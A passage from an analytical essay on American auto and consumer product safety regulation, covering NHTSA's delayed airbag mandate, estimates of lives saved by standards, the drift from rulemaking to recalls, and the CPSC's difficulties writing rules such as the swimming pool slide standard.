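Kahane illustrates this with 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal collisions with other vehicles, all in cars of 1960 design. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121 of them, belts 369 of the remaining 879, and airbags 129 of the 510 still left. Without belts, airbags that cut the risk by the same proportion would have saved about 222 of the 879. NHTSA's 1984 effectiveness ranges likewise imply that an airbag removed only about a tenth of the remaining risk for someone already wearing a lap and shoulder belt.

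### The price of a model year

The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose a safety device would save L lives a year if every car had it, and each model year makes up 1/N of the cars on the road for N years. Building one model year without the device then leads to L/N additional deaths a year for N years, or L in total. Delaying the device by D model years leads to D × L additional deaths. This total doesn't depend on how long cars last, provided the fleet stays about the same size.

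NHTSA's figures fit this rule. In 1984 the agency estimated that putting airbags in 26.67 per cent of 1989 models would save 990 to 2,260 lives over the life of those cars. Scaling that up to all 1989 models gives roughly 3,710 to 8,470 lives. On the same assumptions, the agency estimated that a fully equipped fleet would save 3,710 to 8,490 lives a year.

Adams's 1977 rule would have covered all cars from the 1984 model year, and Dole's rule covered them from the 1990 model year, so D is six. In the meantime, Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and others chose to put passive restraints in some cars, but too few to change the total much. Dole's rule also set quotas for the last three of the six years. A manufacturer using airbags had to put them in 6.67, 16.67 and 26.67 per cent of its cars in those years, which adds up to half a model year and leaves 5.5.

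The low value of L is 1,738, Kahane's estimate of the number of car occupants airbags saved in 2012. (His total of 2,930 includes light trucks, and it is higher than the official 2,213 because he also counts some lives saved indirectly.) The high value is 8,490, the top of the 1984 range.

- Low: 5.5 × 1,738 = about 9,600 lives
- High: 5.5 × 8,490 = about 46,700 lives

The true figure for airbags is probably between the two, since belt use was rising while these cars were on the road. But the manufacturers had planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts. If only 20 per cent of people had used those belts, L could have been as low as 520. Dole's quotas for belts add up to three-quarters of a model year, so D becomes 5.25 and the estimate of lives lost to the delay falls to about 2,700. The number of lives lost therefore depends largely on whether people would have left these belts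 attached.

Six years may also be too short. Manufacturers could still comply without airbags after 1989, so if Adams's rule had led to airbags in every car, the comparison should run closer to the 1998 model year. The calculation also leaves out injuries and light trucks. The evidence supports at least Mashaw and Harfst's more cautious claim that deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags "may well have cost lives".

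### What the standards saved as a whole

NHTSA estimated in 2004 that vehicle safety technologies had saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. Kahane's 2015 update raised the total to 613,501 through 2012, almost entirely because it covered ten more years. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives NHTSA's latest figure, more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019.

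Lives saved can't be counted directly, so Kahane estimates them from the number of deaths. If belts cut the risk of death in cars by 45 per cent, then 100 deaths among belted people imply that 182 would have died without belts, so belts saved 82. He repeats this for each safety technology in the vehicle, starting with the newest, until the car is back to the safety level of the 1950s. He admits that assuming these survivors exist is "a leap of faith", though the percentages come from dozens of separate studies of real crashes.

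A few old rules account for most of the lives saved. Mashaw and Harfst calculate from the 2004 study that Standard 208 accounted for 73.4 per cent of the lives saved in 2002 by technologies tied to federal standards. Six other standards, all dating from the early 1970s or before, bring the share to 97.5 per cent. Standard 208 accounts for so much because it covers seat belts, which protect people in almost every kind of crash. The other early rules dealt with large and obvious hazards, such as rigid steering columns and doors that burst open, and the technologies tied to them had decades to spread through the fleet.

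Energy-absorbing steering assemblies show how much an early start matters. They saved fewer lives than airbags in 2012, 2,407 against 2,930, but they had been in cars since the 1960s and by then had saved about 80,000 people in total, compared with about 43,000 for airbags. Newer technologies can catch up, so the proportions from 2002 are somewhat dated. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, saved 1,362 people in 2012, when only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it.

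### How much of this the rules caused

Mashaw and Harfst doubt that the standards deserve all this credit. Manufacturers introduced each of the eighteen technologies that NHTSA linked to its car standards before a rule required it, and fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when the relevant rule took effect. Yet the 2004 study attributed only 44,483 of the 328,551 lives saved to voluntary improvements. The study also used a baseline in which Americans kept driving cars of 1960 design for forty years and nobody wore a seat belt. Kahane partly concedes this point, writing that without the technologies, deaths might have climbed towards 61,000 a year and the public might then have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits.

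Early installation is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a company that expects a rule has a reason to prepare for it. A rule also covers the cheapest models and the last manufacturers to adopt a technology, which the market may never reach. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate that 63 per cent of the net benefits from 1968 to 2019 came from NHTSA's requirements and the rest from what manufacturers did voluntarily. This is an agency assessing its own work, and the split depends on assumptions about what companies would have done anyway. But the rules were still worth having even if the split is inexact. Simons and colleagues value the benefits of the required part at $10.9 trillion and its costs at $586 billion, so benefits a tenth as large would still exceed the costs. Most of the value comes from pricing lost life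 and quality of life, though; the purely economic benefits are $2.3 trillion.

The reason the death rate fell is also disputed. According to the 2004 study, vehicle occupant deaths would have dropped from 4.61 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 2.18 in 2002 even without the safety technologies. The actual rate in 2002 was 1.25. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that nearly three-quarters of the fall had nothing to do with technologies related to the standards.

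The arithmetic is right, but the share of the reduction credited to vehicles depends on the order of counting. Safer vehicles cut the risk by about 43 per cent, and everything else cut it by about 53 per cent. Vehicles get 28 per cent of the credit if they are counted last and 59 per cent if they are counted first. Kahane avoids this problem by comparing the two reductions directly. For 1960 to 2012, he finds them almost equal, at 56 per cent for vehicles and 57 per cent for everything else.

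Most of the improvement from other causes came between 1965 and 1975, when the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years and many interstate highways opened. But from 1983 to 2012, most of the net improvement came from vehicles and belt use. Kahane counts belt use as part of vehicle safety, so his figure for vehicles also includes the effect of state laws and police campaigns.

Some estimates are far higher than NHTSA's. FairWarning's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* describes work by Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist, who credits federal and state measures of all kinds with preventing 5.8 million deaths from 1968 to 2015, or about 121,000 a year. If people in cars and light trucks had died at the 1960 rate per mile in 2012, about 113,000 would have died that year, so Robertson apparently expected travel to become more dangerous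 without the measures. That assumption seems hard to defend, given how much other causes reduced the risk.

### Children, belt laws and public consent

An airbag has to inflate just before the occupant hits the dashboard or steering wheel. A child who is unbelted or leaning forward may already be at the dashboard when the bag inflates. General Motors told a safety conference in August 1969, a month after the government's first notice on airbags, that an inflating bag could severely injure a small child close to the instrument panel. Manufacturers also feared lawsuits, and supporters of airbags suspected them of stalling, but the warning about children was correct.

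The law review note *The Deployment of Car Manufacturers into a Sea of Product Liability* reports that by 1 November 1997, airbags had killed 87 people in confirmed cases, 49 of them children, and had saved more than 2,620. One lawsuit against Volvo concerned a child who died in a crash at seven miles an hour. The company replied that the child was unbelted and that the adults had ignored the warnings in the car.

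About thirty people survived for each one killed. That would be a good result for most safety devices if the same people had carried the risk and received the benefit, but Kahane reports significant benefits for nearly all occupants aged 13 and over, and a risk to younger passengers. A government that makes such a device compulsory endangers children to protect adults, many of whom could have protected themselves by fastening a belt.

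NHTSA and the manufacturers changed the design in stages. Redesigned airbags arrived in the 1998 and 1999 models, and some pickup trucks without a proper rear seat got a manual switch to turn off the passenger airbag. In May 2000 the agency issued a rule for advanced airbags, which switch themselves off or inflate less dangerously when a child is in front. Later amendments raised the speed of the crash test that uses a belted dummy the size of a small woman from 30 to 35 miles an hour. Hollowell, who spent 32 years at NHTSA, considers this joint effort with the industry, insurers and safety advocates a success. Part of the remedy was much simpler, because a child properly restrained in the back seat is not exposed to the front airbag.

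Belt laws are another reason for caution. In 1984 NHTSA estimated that laws in every state would save 5,920 to 7,510 lives a year if they raised belt use to 70 per cent. That was comparable to the forecast for airbags and required no new equipment. An airbag system would have cost a car's owner $364 over its lifetime and saved at most $158 in insurance premiums. By Kahane's estimates, the number of lives saved each year by all vehicle safety technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, mainly because states passed belt laws. That increase is more than twice the number of lives airbags were saving each year by 2012.

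The country could have had both, and a Secretary of Transportation could not pass a state's belt law. But without the escape clause in Dole's rule, car makers would have had less reason to lobby for belt laws. A complete account of the delay would therefore subtract some of the lives that belt laws saved, though there is no good way to tell how many.

Mandates could also achieve only what the public would accept. Supporters of the ignition interlock estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned it. If airbags had killed many children in the late 1970s, when Congress could still veto the standard, the deaths might have ended compulsory airbags for good.

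An earlier mandate would probably have brought the deaths forward and also exposed the flaw sooner. The harm would have depended on how many cars had the first design when investigators understood the problem. A requirement covering every new car in the mid-1970s would have been dangerous in this respect, because fewer people wore belts then.

Coleman's demonstration would have been much safer, since its 440,000 airbag cars were around a twentieth of one year's production. Using the same low and high values of L, their airbags would have saved roughly 90 to 425 people over the cars' lifetimes. At the 1997 ratio, they would have killed between three and fourteen. This rough estimate suggests that careful investigators could have found the problem while it affected fewer than half a million cars.

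The actual delay brought little of this benefit. Despite the 1969 warning, manufacturers still sold airbags in the 1990s that killed children in minor crashes. For about eight years, no airbags were on sale to the American public, and engineers could learn how airbags behaved in real crashes only from the ageing cars of the early trials.

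## How courts and presidents moved NHTSA from standards to recalls

The delay to airbags was part of a wider slowdown. NHTSA reported in 2004 that no major new safety standard had taken effect between 1974 and 1986. Recalls grew over the same period, and in some years of the late 1970s manufacturers recalled more cars than they sold in the United States. In 1966, Congress had broadly expected more new standards and fewer recalls.

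Mashaw and Harfst attribute the change to "legal culture", meaning the combined message that judges, Congress and the president send an agency about which kinds of action are legitimate. In their account, judges made standards hard to defend and recalls easy to win, Congress and the president reinforced this, and NHTSA adapted. They had made this argument by 1987 and developed it in a 1990 book. Legal scholars have cited their work ever since as evidence that court review "ossifies" rulemaking, making it so slow and risky that agencies avoid it.

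### Six losses in ten cases

Federal appeals courts decided ten challenges to NHTSA's safety rules between 1968 and 1978, and the agency lost six. It won the first two, then lost three in 1972, including the Chrysler case over the test dummy. Tyre companies and dealers brought three of the six successful challenges.

NHTSA's loss rate in court depends on the end date chosen. *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (Coglianese, 2013), a law professor's statement to a Senate subcommittee, lists three more cases that NHTSA won in 1979. Including them gives six losses in thirteen cases. But the six losses included the cases over the agency's two most ambitious rules, on passive restraints and antilock brakes.

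In PACCAR (1978), a truck maker challenged a standard that limited the stopping distance of heavy trucks. The standard was meant to bring in antilock brakes, which keep wheels from locking and skidding. The Ninth Circuit ruled against NHTSA. According to Mashaw and Harfst, judges in the early cases wanted "real world" evidence that a technology was feasible. Pre-enforcement review made such evidence almost impossible to supply for equipment that few vehicles had yet.

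The judges had some reason for caution. A fault in a mandatory brake could endanger people in every new truck, and such worries can be justified, since early airbags killed children. A trial fleet like the one Coleman negotiated could have supplied the evidence, but he needed the manufacturers' agreement to get that fleet.

The losses were worse because they came as NHTSA was moving from detailed rules for individual parts, which took a lot of work to defend and update, to broad performance standards that left the engineering to manufacturers. These standards depended most on forecasts of what companies could achieve. After PACCAR, NHTSA did not issue a new antilock rule for trucks until 1995, when the technology was already in widespread use and four years after Congress had ordered the agency to resume work on one.

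In 1974 the D.C. Circuit struck down parts of a labelling rule for retreaded tyres because the risk seemed too small and the cost too high. It left two other parts in force because Congress had specifically ordered them, and remarked that "no administrative procedure test applies to an Act of Congress". NHTSA therefore had much more protection in court when it carried out a specific instruction from Congress than when it used the general power that advocates had won in 1966.

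### Why recalls were easier to defend

In the same decade, NHTSA won a series of recall cases over parts such as wheels, windscreen wipers and carburettors. Judges accepted that a vehicle had a defect if more than a trivial number of safety-related parts failed. The agency did not have to explain the failures or show that they had hurt anyone. It could also count parts that broke because owners had overloaded their vehicles, if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the overloading.

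This burden of proof was much lighter than the one for standards. Officials could defend a recall by counting broken parts, while defending a standard required showing that a device would work in millions of cars not yet built. Recalls also resembled the lawsuits that judges already heard from consumers injured by faulty products, and courts were making those lawsuits easier to win too.

Congress strengthened the recall power in the same 1974 law that banned the ignition interlock. The law required manufacturers to repair defects free of charge, which closed the main gap in the 1966 text. It also required them to report more to the agency, doubled the penalties, and gave NHTSA the power to issue subpoenas and inspect factories. The White House began to review the costs and benefits of safety standards in the mid-1970s but left recalls out of the review.

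These changes altered how the agency worked internally. By 1978, new procedures had put lawyers and policy analysts in charge of rulemaking. The head of the rulemaking office, who sided with the engineers and believed standards should force manufacturers to develop new technology, had gone to a research facility in East Liberty, Ohio. A specialist in cost-benefit planning had replaced him.

A recall can bring a car up to the standard its maker intended, but it can't raise that standard for every car. In the 1980s NHTSA tried to make General Motors recall its "X" cars, claiming that the rear wheels locked too early under braking. The D.C. Circuit found that these cars were no worse than comparable models from other companies, and said that a weakness common to the whole industry was a matter for rulemaking. In *The Road to Transportation Justice*, Saylor applies the same point to sport utility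 vehicles (SUVs) and pickups, whose height and weight endanger other people even when nothing is broken.

### White House review and the 1981 relief package

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 promising to relieve the car industry, which was losing sales and jobs at an unprecedented rate. He issued Executive Order 12291, which made NHTSA and many other agencies justify new rules under the most demanding cost-benefit test the federal government had yet used. The Office of Management and Budget enforced the order.

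The order applied only "to the extent permitted by law", and Reagan's officials argued that it helped him meet his constitutional duty to see that the laws were faithfully executed. Opponents in Congress thought Reagan was taking over Congress's powers. Both sides had a point. Comparing costs with benefits can stop an agency from using scarce staff time on small risks. But Congress had made safety the overriding consideration in the 1966 Act, and the order gave cost a far larger role even though the Act had not changed.

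A later dispute shows how budget office review could weaken a rule. In 2000 Congress ordered NHTSA to require a warning for underinflated tyres. The agency wanted systems that measured pressure directly. The budget office preferred to let manufacturers use an indirect method that relied on antilock brakes, because it was cheaper and might encourage companies to fit those brakes to more cars. NHTSA compromised by allowing the indirect method for the first few years. In 2003 the Second Circuit rejected the compromise because Congress had asked for a system that could detect an underinflated tyre, and the indirect method detected one only half the time. NHTSA issued a corrected rule in 2005.

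In April 1981, Reagan also announced relief for car makers, with NHTSA and the Environmental Protection Agency planning to withdraw or relax 34 regulations. NHTSA's share covered passive restraints, drivers' fields of view, tyre grading, hydraulic brakes and several other subjects. The administration expected it to save manufacturers $600 million in investment over five years and consumers $5 billion. In Reagan's first sixteen months, NHTSA relaxed or withdrew existing rules, or dropped pending ones, 21 times and proposed to do so another 19 times.

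Mashaw and Harfst think NHTSA was the wrong target because it had put no significant safety rule into effect since 1974. Their point holds for past costs, but the passive-restraint requirement was about to take effect, and NHTSA expected it to cost about $1 billion. A more serious criticism is that the administration dropped most rules without the analysis that its own order required for making them. The main example was the 1981 decision to abolish the passive-restraint requirement. The Supreme Court later rejected that decision for lack of adequate reasons.

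### Raymond Peck and Diane Steed

Reagan's first NHTSA administrator was Raymond Peck, a coal industry lobbyist with no evident background in car safety. He told the Senate that the government should regulate only when doing so was cost-effective and there was "no practicable alternative". Since driver error contributed to most accidents, an official could nearly always argue that persuading people to drive better was an alternative. Diane Steed, a former regulatory analyst at the budget office, succeeded him in 1983 and became the longest-serving administrator in the agency's history.

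The political scientist Marissa Golden interviewed NHTSA's career staff about this period, and Mashaw and Harfst draw on her account. An engineer told her about a proposed rule on child-resistant hooks in rear seats, which would cost an estimated one dollar per car. Peck never said he opposed the rule, but he kept returning the proposal and asking for a hook that would cost 97 cents. Other employees described the same method under both administrators, and one said "everything was researched to death".

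Requesting more research protected an administrator who did not want to regulate, because it looked responsible and gave opponents nothing to attack. A formal refusal would have needed reasons, which opponents could have challenged in court or in Congress. Staff who remembered the court defeats of the 1970s and the anger over the interlock were already cautious, so few of them resisted.

NHTSA's operating budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988, a cut of almost a fifth. If those figures are nominal, the real cut was much larger, because consumer prices rose by more than half. Repeated layoffs, and the fear of more, helped drive out nearly a third of the professional staff, including many of the mid-level engineers needed to write rules. The remaining staff had to produce more analysis for each proposal, with fewer people able to do it. Only the research staff gained,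 because administrators with no plans for new rules let them choose their own projects.

Apart from passive restraints, Steed's NHTSA issued only one new safety standard, for a centre rear brake light. It put most of its effort into drunk driving, seat belt use and driver training. This priority was partly defensible, since belt laws reduced deaths in the mid-1980s more than any new vehicle technology did. But the agency left its engineers' proposals unanswered, and it could have responded to them while still working to persuade drivers.

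### Why courts and Congress did not intervene

Reagan's appointees had little reason to fear a lawsuit for doing nothing. Mashaw observed in 2003 that when NHTSA did nothing, "it always wins". Judges can examine an agency's reasons for a decision, but they have little to examine when it hasn't made one. They are also reluctant to choose an agency's priorities, because they consider that a job for the elected branches and see only the problem a litigant brings them. Unless Congress has set a deadline, an agency can usually say it is still studying the question.

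The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on passive restraints did not change this, because it required the agency to give reasons for revoking a final rule, and most of the rules that Reagan's appointees inherited were unfinished. President Carter's administrator, Joan Claybrook, had worked for Nader and had helped draft the original law as a congressional aide. She started many rules, but the procedure had become so slow that she could not complete most of them in one presidential term, and her successors dropped the unfinished ones.

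Advocates sometimes won in court when NHTSA suspended an existing rule. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to restore its grades for tyre wear, which it had suspended because it said the tests were not accurate enough. The judges compared its explanation to a manual "for the compulsive perfectionist". Two decades later, the same court refused to consider Public Citizen's complaint that the revised tyre-pressure rule was too weak, because the group could not show that the rule put its own members at a sufficiently definite risk. A manufacturer can usually show that a rule harms it if the rule forces it to buy new equipment.

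Congress could have ended the stalemate by ordering specific rules. But in 1981 John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, became chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which controlled car safety bills. Dingell, whose district included Ford's headquarters, protected the car industry, although he supported most health and environmental regulation and fiercely criticised Executive Order 12291 as a way around the law. Between 1982 and 1991 the Senate passed, without opposition, three bills that would have required NHTSA to act on particular hazards, but all three died in the House. James Scheuer, a committee member who defended airbags, lost his subcommittee chairmanship in a reorganisation.

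The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, claimed in 1989 that the measures Dingell had opposed could have saved 100,000 lives if they had taken effect when first proposed. That is probably too high, since even the upper estimate for a six-year delay to airbags is about 47,000. It is clearer that Dingell, as chairman, could keep a bill with unanimous Senate support from reaching a House vote. This let him weaken the 1966 Act without persuading a majority, and it stopped the Act's supporters from using their majority to strengthen it. He lost the chairmanship when Republicans took control of the House in 1995.

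### Rules that follow the industry

NHTSA began to issue important standards again after 2000, mostly because Congress told it to. It adopted eight major safety rules between 2003 and 2013. Mashaw and Harfst find that all eight largely required equipment that manufacturers were already installing, had promised to install or could easily adopt from existing designs. They describe this as a change from forcing manufacturers to develop new technology to spreading technology that already existed.

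Electronic stability control is their main example. Congress asked for a rule on rollovers in 2005. NHTSA proposed one in September 2006 and issued the final version only seven months later. It took its definition of the device from an industry body and based the performance test on cars already on sale, so 98 per cent of existing systems passed. Manufacturers had put the device in 29 per cent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 per cent by 2011. NHTSA required it in 95 per cent of 2011 models and in all light vehicles after that.

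Nobody had much reason to sue. The average cost was $58 per vehicle, and NHTSA estimated that a fully equipped fleet would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. It credited the rule with 1,547 to 2,534 of them. Mashaw and Harfst object that this assumes manufacturers would never have equipped more than 71 per cent of new vehicles without the rule, although Ford had already announced that all its vehicles would have the device. They extend the industry's trend and estimate that, without a rule, every new vehicle would have had it by some time between 2012 and 2015.

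Their objection is sound, but the rule still had a useful effect. If manufacturers would otherwise have equipped 71 per cent of 2011 models and every 2012 model, the rule brought protection forward for 24 per cent of one year's vehicles. If they would have taken until 2015, rising evenly, the total is about two-thirds of a year's vehicles. Across both cases, NHTSA's estimate of the device's benefits implies roughly 1,300 to 6,500 lives saved over the life of those vehicles. This is a single gain rather than an annual one, and it leaves out any effect on 2009 and 2010 models, but it is still large for a cheap rule that took seven months.

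Rules like this also bring safety equipment to the cheapest models sooner. Manufacturers tend to introduce it in luxury cars, and a requirement for every vehicle stops them from leaving poorer buyers until last. But the approach can become absurd. In 2009 NHTSA proposed requiring certain power windows to reverse when they hit an obstruction, and estimated both the costs and the benefits at zero because effectively the whole industry already complied. It withdrew the proposal in 2011.

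The larger weakness concerns hazards that manufacturers have little market incentive to reduce. In 2003 senators heard that rollovers and collisions between mismatched vehicles each caused roughly 2,000 deaths a year. Buyers have reason to want protection from rollovers, but much less reason to pay for a design that protects people in the other car. NHTSA required stability control, which helps prevent rollovers, but left the problem of mismatched vehicles to a voluntary agreement among manufacturers.

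According to research cited by Saylor, the agreement brought at best a moderate improvement for light trucks as a group and no significant improvement for pickups. In 2016 SUVs were still 28 per cent more likely than cars to kill the occupants of a car they hit, and pickups were 158 per cent more likely. Saylor blames an approach that treats the vehicle's buyer as the person to protect. The legal-culture explanation also fits, because an agency that avoids getting ahead of the industry will do least where the industry has no commercial reason to act.

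NHTSA came to avoid most litigation over its safety rules. Courts ruled on 17 challenges in the agency's first twenty years but only seven in the next thirty, and no major manufacturer brought any of those seven.

### Whether recalls reduce crashes

Recalls, meanwhile, continued to grow. Manufacturers recalled nearly 100 million vehicles in 2014 and 2015, or about two for every five on American roads. Some recalls dealt with obvious dangers, such as Takata airbags that could explode, but nobody has shown that the programme as a whole makes driving much safer.

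A 2008 study for Congress examined 5,471 crashes and attributed only 130 of them, or 2.4 per cent, to the condition of the vehicle. Many of those involved tyres or brakes that owners had let wear out, and a recall would not have fixed them. A 2014 estimate that excluded poor maintenance put the share below one per cent. Owners also leave more than 20 per cent of recalled vehicles unrepaired, according to Saylor.

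Two studies by the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva suggest that recalls do improve safety. The first, in 2011, estimated that recalling a model reduced its accidents by an average of ten per cent. The second, in 2013, suggested that recalls of new models made accidents less severe over time. Kevin McDonald, a critic of the recall programme, replied that the first study had not controlled for several other possible causes. Its estimate is also hard to reconcile with the crash investigations. If defects cause one or two per cent of crashes, repairing them could not cut a model's accidents by a tenth unless recalled models had been unusually dangerous or the warning also made owners drive more carefully.

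NHTSA has never compared the costs and benefits of recalls. Mashaw and Harfst's rough estimate is that recalls cost about $4 billion a year, assuming that owners return every vehicle, repairs average $100 per vehicle, and manufacturers lose at least as much again indirectly. By comparison, the middle estimate of the cost of all NHTSA's major standards from 2002 to 2012 was $5.5 billion a year. The recall estimate doesn't count the defects that companies avoid because they fear a recall. Preventing those defects may be the programme's most useful effect, but it is very difficult to measure.

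### Did NHTSA really retreat?

Coglianese disputes the central claim that defeats in court drove NHTSA away from rulemaking. The agency lost three cases in 1972 but still issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before 1972. Proposed rules dipped in 1973, rose above their 1972 level in 1974, and fell sharply after Congress banned the interlock in October 1974. This timing suggests that Congress discouraged the agency more than the courts did.

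He also doubts that the courts were as hostile as the first ten cases suggest. NHTSA won 14 of 23 cases (61 per cent) outright from 1968 to 2013, and he estimates that any given car safety rule had about a 2 per cent chance of facing a court decision. Most defeats required only limited changes. After the Chrysler ruling, the agency produced a new dummy specification in about nine months.

Coglianese suggests other reasons for the decline. Once a new agency has standards for brakes, belts and steering, it needs fewer new ones. Some early rules simply copied industry specifications. Public enthusiasm had also weakened by the mid-1970s, and NHTSA's budget for operations and research had been falling since 1972. A House committee that looked into the delays in 1976 blamed technical complexity, weak public support, industry resistance, demands for economic analysis and political interference,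 and did not mention the courts.

In their 2017 reply, Mashaw and Harfst say that counting rules and lawsuits does not show how the rules' requirements changed. The 2 per cent risk of a court decision is low partly because NHTSA stopped issuing rules that manufacturers would think worth challenging. They also point out that the number of vehicles recalled each year grew by 132 per cent between 1966–1985 and 1986–2015, while registered vehicles grew by 64 per cent.

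The disagreement depends heavily on what each side counts. The table below takes its figures on standards from Coglianese and its figures on recalls from Mashaw and Harfst.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rules issued per year | 49 (1967–1976) | 19 (1977–1986) | The volume of rulemaking, including minor amendments |
| Separate safety standards | 46 in force in 1974 | 19 more by 2003 | New subjects, but not changes to existing standards |
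| Cost of standards per car, in 2002 dollars | $268 (1968–1978) | $760 (1991–2001) | The burden of all standards in force, whatever their age |
| Vehicles in all defect recalls per year | 6.6 million (1966–1985) | 15.4 million (1986–2015) | The size of the recall system, including recalls that companies began themselves |
| Vehicles in recalls that followed an NHTSA investigation, per year | 3.9 million (1966–1985) | 8.2 million (1986–2015) | The agency's own enforcement, as far as its records identify it |

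The rising cost per car is weaker evidence that NHTSA kept regulating than it looks, because airbags and a side-impact test account for nearly all the increase between 1974 and 2001, and Congress had ordered the airbag rule. NHTSA examined 59 standards in 2004 and could not find any effect on the cost or weight of cars from 45 of them. Coglianese is right that the agency stayed busy, but these figures support the claim that few of its later rules required much of manufacturers.

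The evidence on recalls in the 1970s favours Coglianese. The total rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to 33 million in the next five years and 39 million in the five after that, but companies began many of these recalls themselves. Mashaw and Harfst report that NHTSA influenced 19, 61 and 57 per cent of recalls in those three periods, which implies roughly 3 million, 20 million and 22 million vehicles. Most of the increase in NHTSA-influenced recalls therefore came before the agency won its main recall cases between 1975 and 1977. Coglianese's narrower count, which leaves out recalls for breaches of a standard, shows that recalls begun by NHTSA fell just after the 1972 losses. Recalls grew faster than the number of cars only later.

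These figures make it unlikely that court defeats alone caused the retreat. Mashaw and Harfst's explanation, which also includes Congress and the president, fits the timing better but is harder to test, because almost any pressure on the agency can count as legal culture. New standards declined partly because a mature agency has less left to regulate, but that does not explain why NHTSA took 17 years after PACCAR to require antilock brakes on heavy trucks.

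## Why the Consumer Product Safety Commission found rules hard to write

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had a difficult rulemaking procedure from the start, whereas NHTSA's was fairly simple until judges and presidents made it harder. In 1972 Congress asked outside groups to draft the commission's standards and told judges to review those standards more closely than usual. In 1981 Congress ended outside drafting, but required the commission to leave most products to voluntary standards and to prove more before issuing a rule. Congress also restricted what the commission could tell the public about a named company's product, so warnings were a poor substitute for rules.

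### Outside groups as drafters

Under the 1972 Act, the commission began work on a standard by publishing a notice inviting "any person" to offer to write it. The group it chose, called the offeror, wrote a draft. The commission could revise the draft, publish it as a proposed rule, and take written and oral comments. Congress wanted as much public participation as possible, and engineers, doctors and manufacturers knew more about most products than a new agency did.

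The first standard that the CPSC proposed this way was for swimming pool slides. Some adults had slid head first into shallow water, hit the bottom and suffered paralysis. The National Swimming Pool Institute, a trade association, petitioned the commission for a standard in May 1973, along with Aqua Slide 'N' Dive, which had made 95 per cent of the slides in use. Aqua Slide admitted that it wanted to avoid a ban or a forced buy-back.

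The commission rejected the first offers in September 1974. It explained the next month that they did not properly follow its regulations on developing standards (CPSC, 1974). It also had doubts about their heavy reliance on existing engineering data, the part consumers would play, and the use of commission money for administrative expenses. After a second invitation, it accepted an offer from the institute in January 1975. The institute's committee included two pool builders, an orthopaedic surgeon, the president of Aqua Slide, a consumer spokesman and a newspaper's sports editor. The committee delivered a draft in May, and the commission issued the final standard on 19 January 1976 (CPSC, 1976).

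The process took almost 32 months from the petition. The commission spent about twenty of those months choosing an offeror, the outside group that would develop the standard, while the committee wrote its draft in only about four. Outside drafting also saved the commission less work than Congress might have hoped. The commission's staff rewrote the warning signs, and they replaced the limits on water depth with recommendations because the commission decided it had no power over installation. The commission also had to hire a consulting firm, Battelle Columbus Laboratories, to study the economic effects.

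### The evidence judges demanded

Aqua Slide asked for a safety standard, then challenged the one the Commission issued. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive Corporation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Roney (1978) of the Fifth Circuit struck out the requirements for warning signs, installation instructions and a chain across the ladder.

Courts usually overturn a rule only if it is arbitrary and capricious. Congress wanted closer scrutiny of consumer product rules, so it required "substantial evidence" for the commission's findings. Judges normally apply that test after a formal hearing in which lawyers cross-examine witnesses, but Congress had given the commission an informal procedure to save time. Judge Roney, who called this combination a "legislative anomaly", therefore had to look for the evidence in almost 2,000 unindexed pages of letters, advertisements and reports.

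Paraplegia was a terrible injury but a very rare one. The commission had found no more than 11 cases in six years, and the institute put the risk at about one in 10 million. Roney thought that even a risk this small could justify a standard that actually promised to reduce it, but the commission had not tested its signs. A committee member who tested the institute's version for two days reported that few people did more than glance at it. The commission's staff also expected the industry to lose 20 per cent of its sales over six years. The commission released this estimate after the comment period had closed, when critics had no realistic chance to dispute it.

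Deeper water would make paralysis less likely, but a slide in deep water might attract small children who could drown. The commission relied on the chain and a warning sign to keep them off. The only test of the chain took place at a consultant's own pool, with his neighbours' children. Roney also gave the experts' opinions less weight because they came from private consultants rather than government staff. Congress had designed the offeror process to bring in outside knowledge, but the process made the standard harder to defend in court.

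Judge Wisdom agreed with the outcome and also rejected the late economic study, but he thought Roney had demanded too much proof about the signs. He considered it reasonable to assume that some first-time sliders would read a warning, and the commission only had to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. Wisdom's view of the signs seems better. Roney had a stronger argument about the chain, because if the chain failed, the standard could have prevented paralysis in adults but led to children drowning. The rest of the standard stayed in force, and the CPSC published revisions in December 1978.

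The Fifth Circuit's next major ruling against the commission was more discouraging than Aqua Slide, which could be seen as a penalty for careless work. In April 1982 the commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the commission had laboratory and in-home tests that found significantly more formaldehyde in homes with the foam. It had also investigated residents' complaints and drawn on a report by the National Academy of Sciences. The judges held that this was not substantial evidence and overturned the ban.

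### What Congress added in 1981

Section 7(b) of the Act now requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard if following it would eliminate or "adequately reduce" the risk and substantial compliance is likely. The commission can write its own rule only if the standard is too weak or too many companies would ignore it.

The commission may begin writing a rule with an advance notice that describes the hazard and the possible remedies. The notice invites anyone to submit an existing standard or to promise to write a voluntary one. If a standards body then approves a voluntary standard that is likely to reduce the risk adequately and that most companies are likely to follow, the commission must drop its own rule, even if the voluntary standard has not yet taken effect. An industry that wants to avoid a rule can do so by improving its own standard, which is a good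 result if the improvement works.

To continue, the commission publishes a proposed rule with an analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives. Congress allowed twelve months to reach this stage and another 60 days to issue or withdraw the rule, but the commission can extend both periods for good cause. Before it issues the final rule, it must find that:

- the product carries an unreasonable risk of injury, the rule is reasonably needed to reduce it, and issuing the rule serves the public interest;
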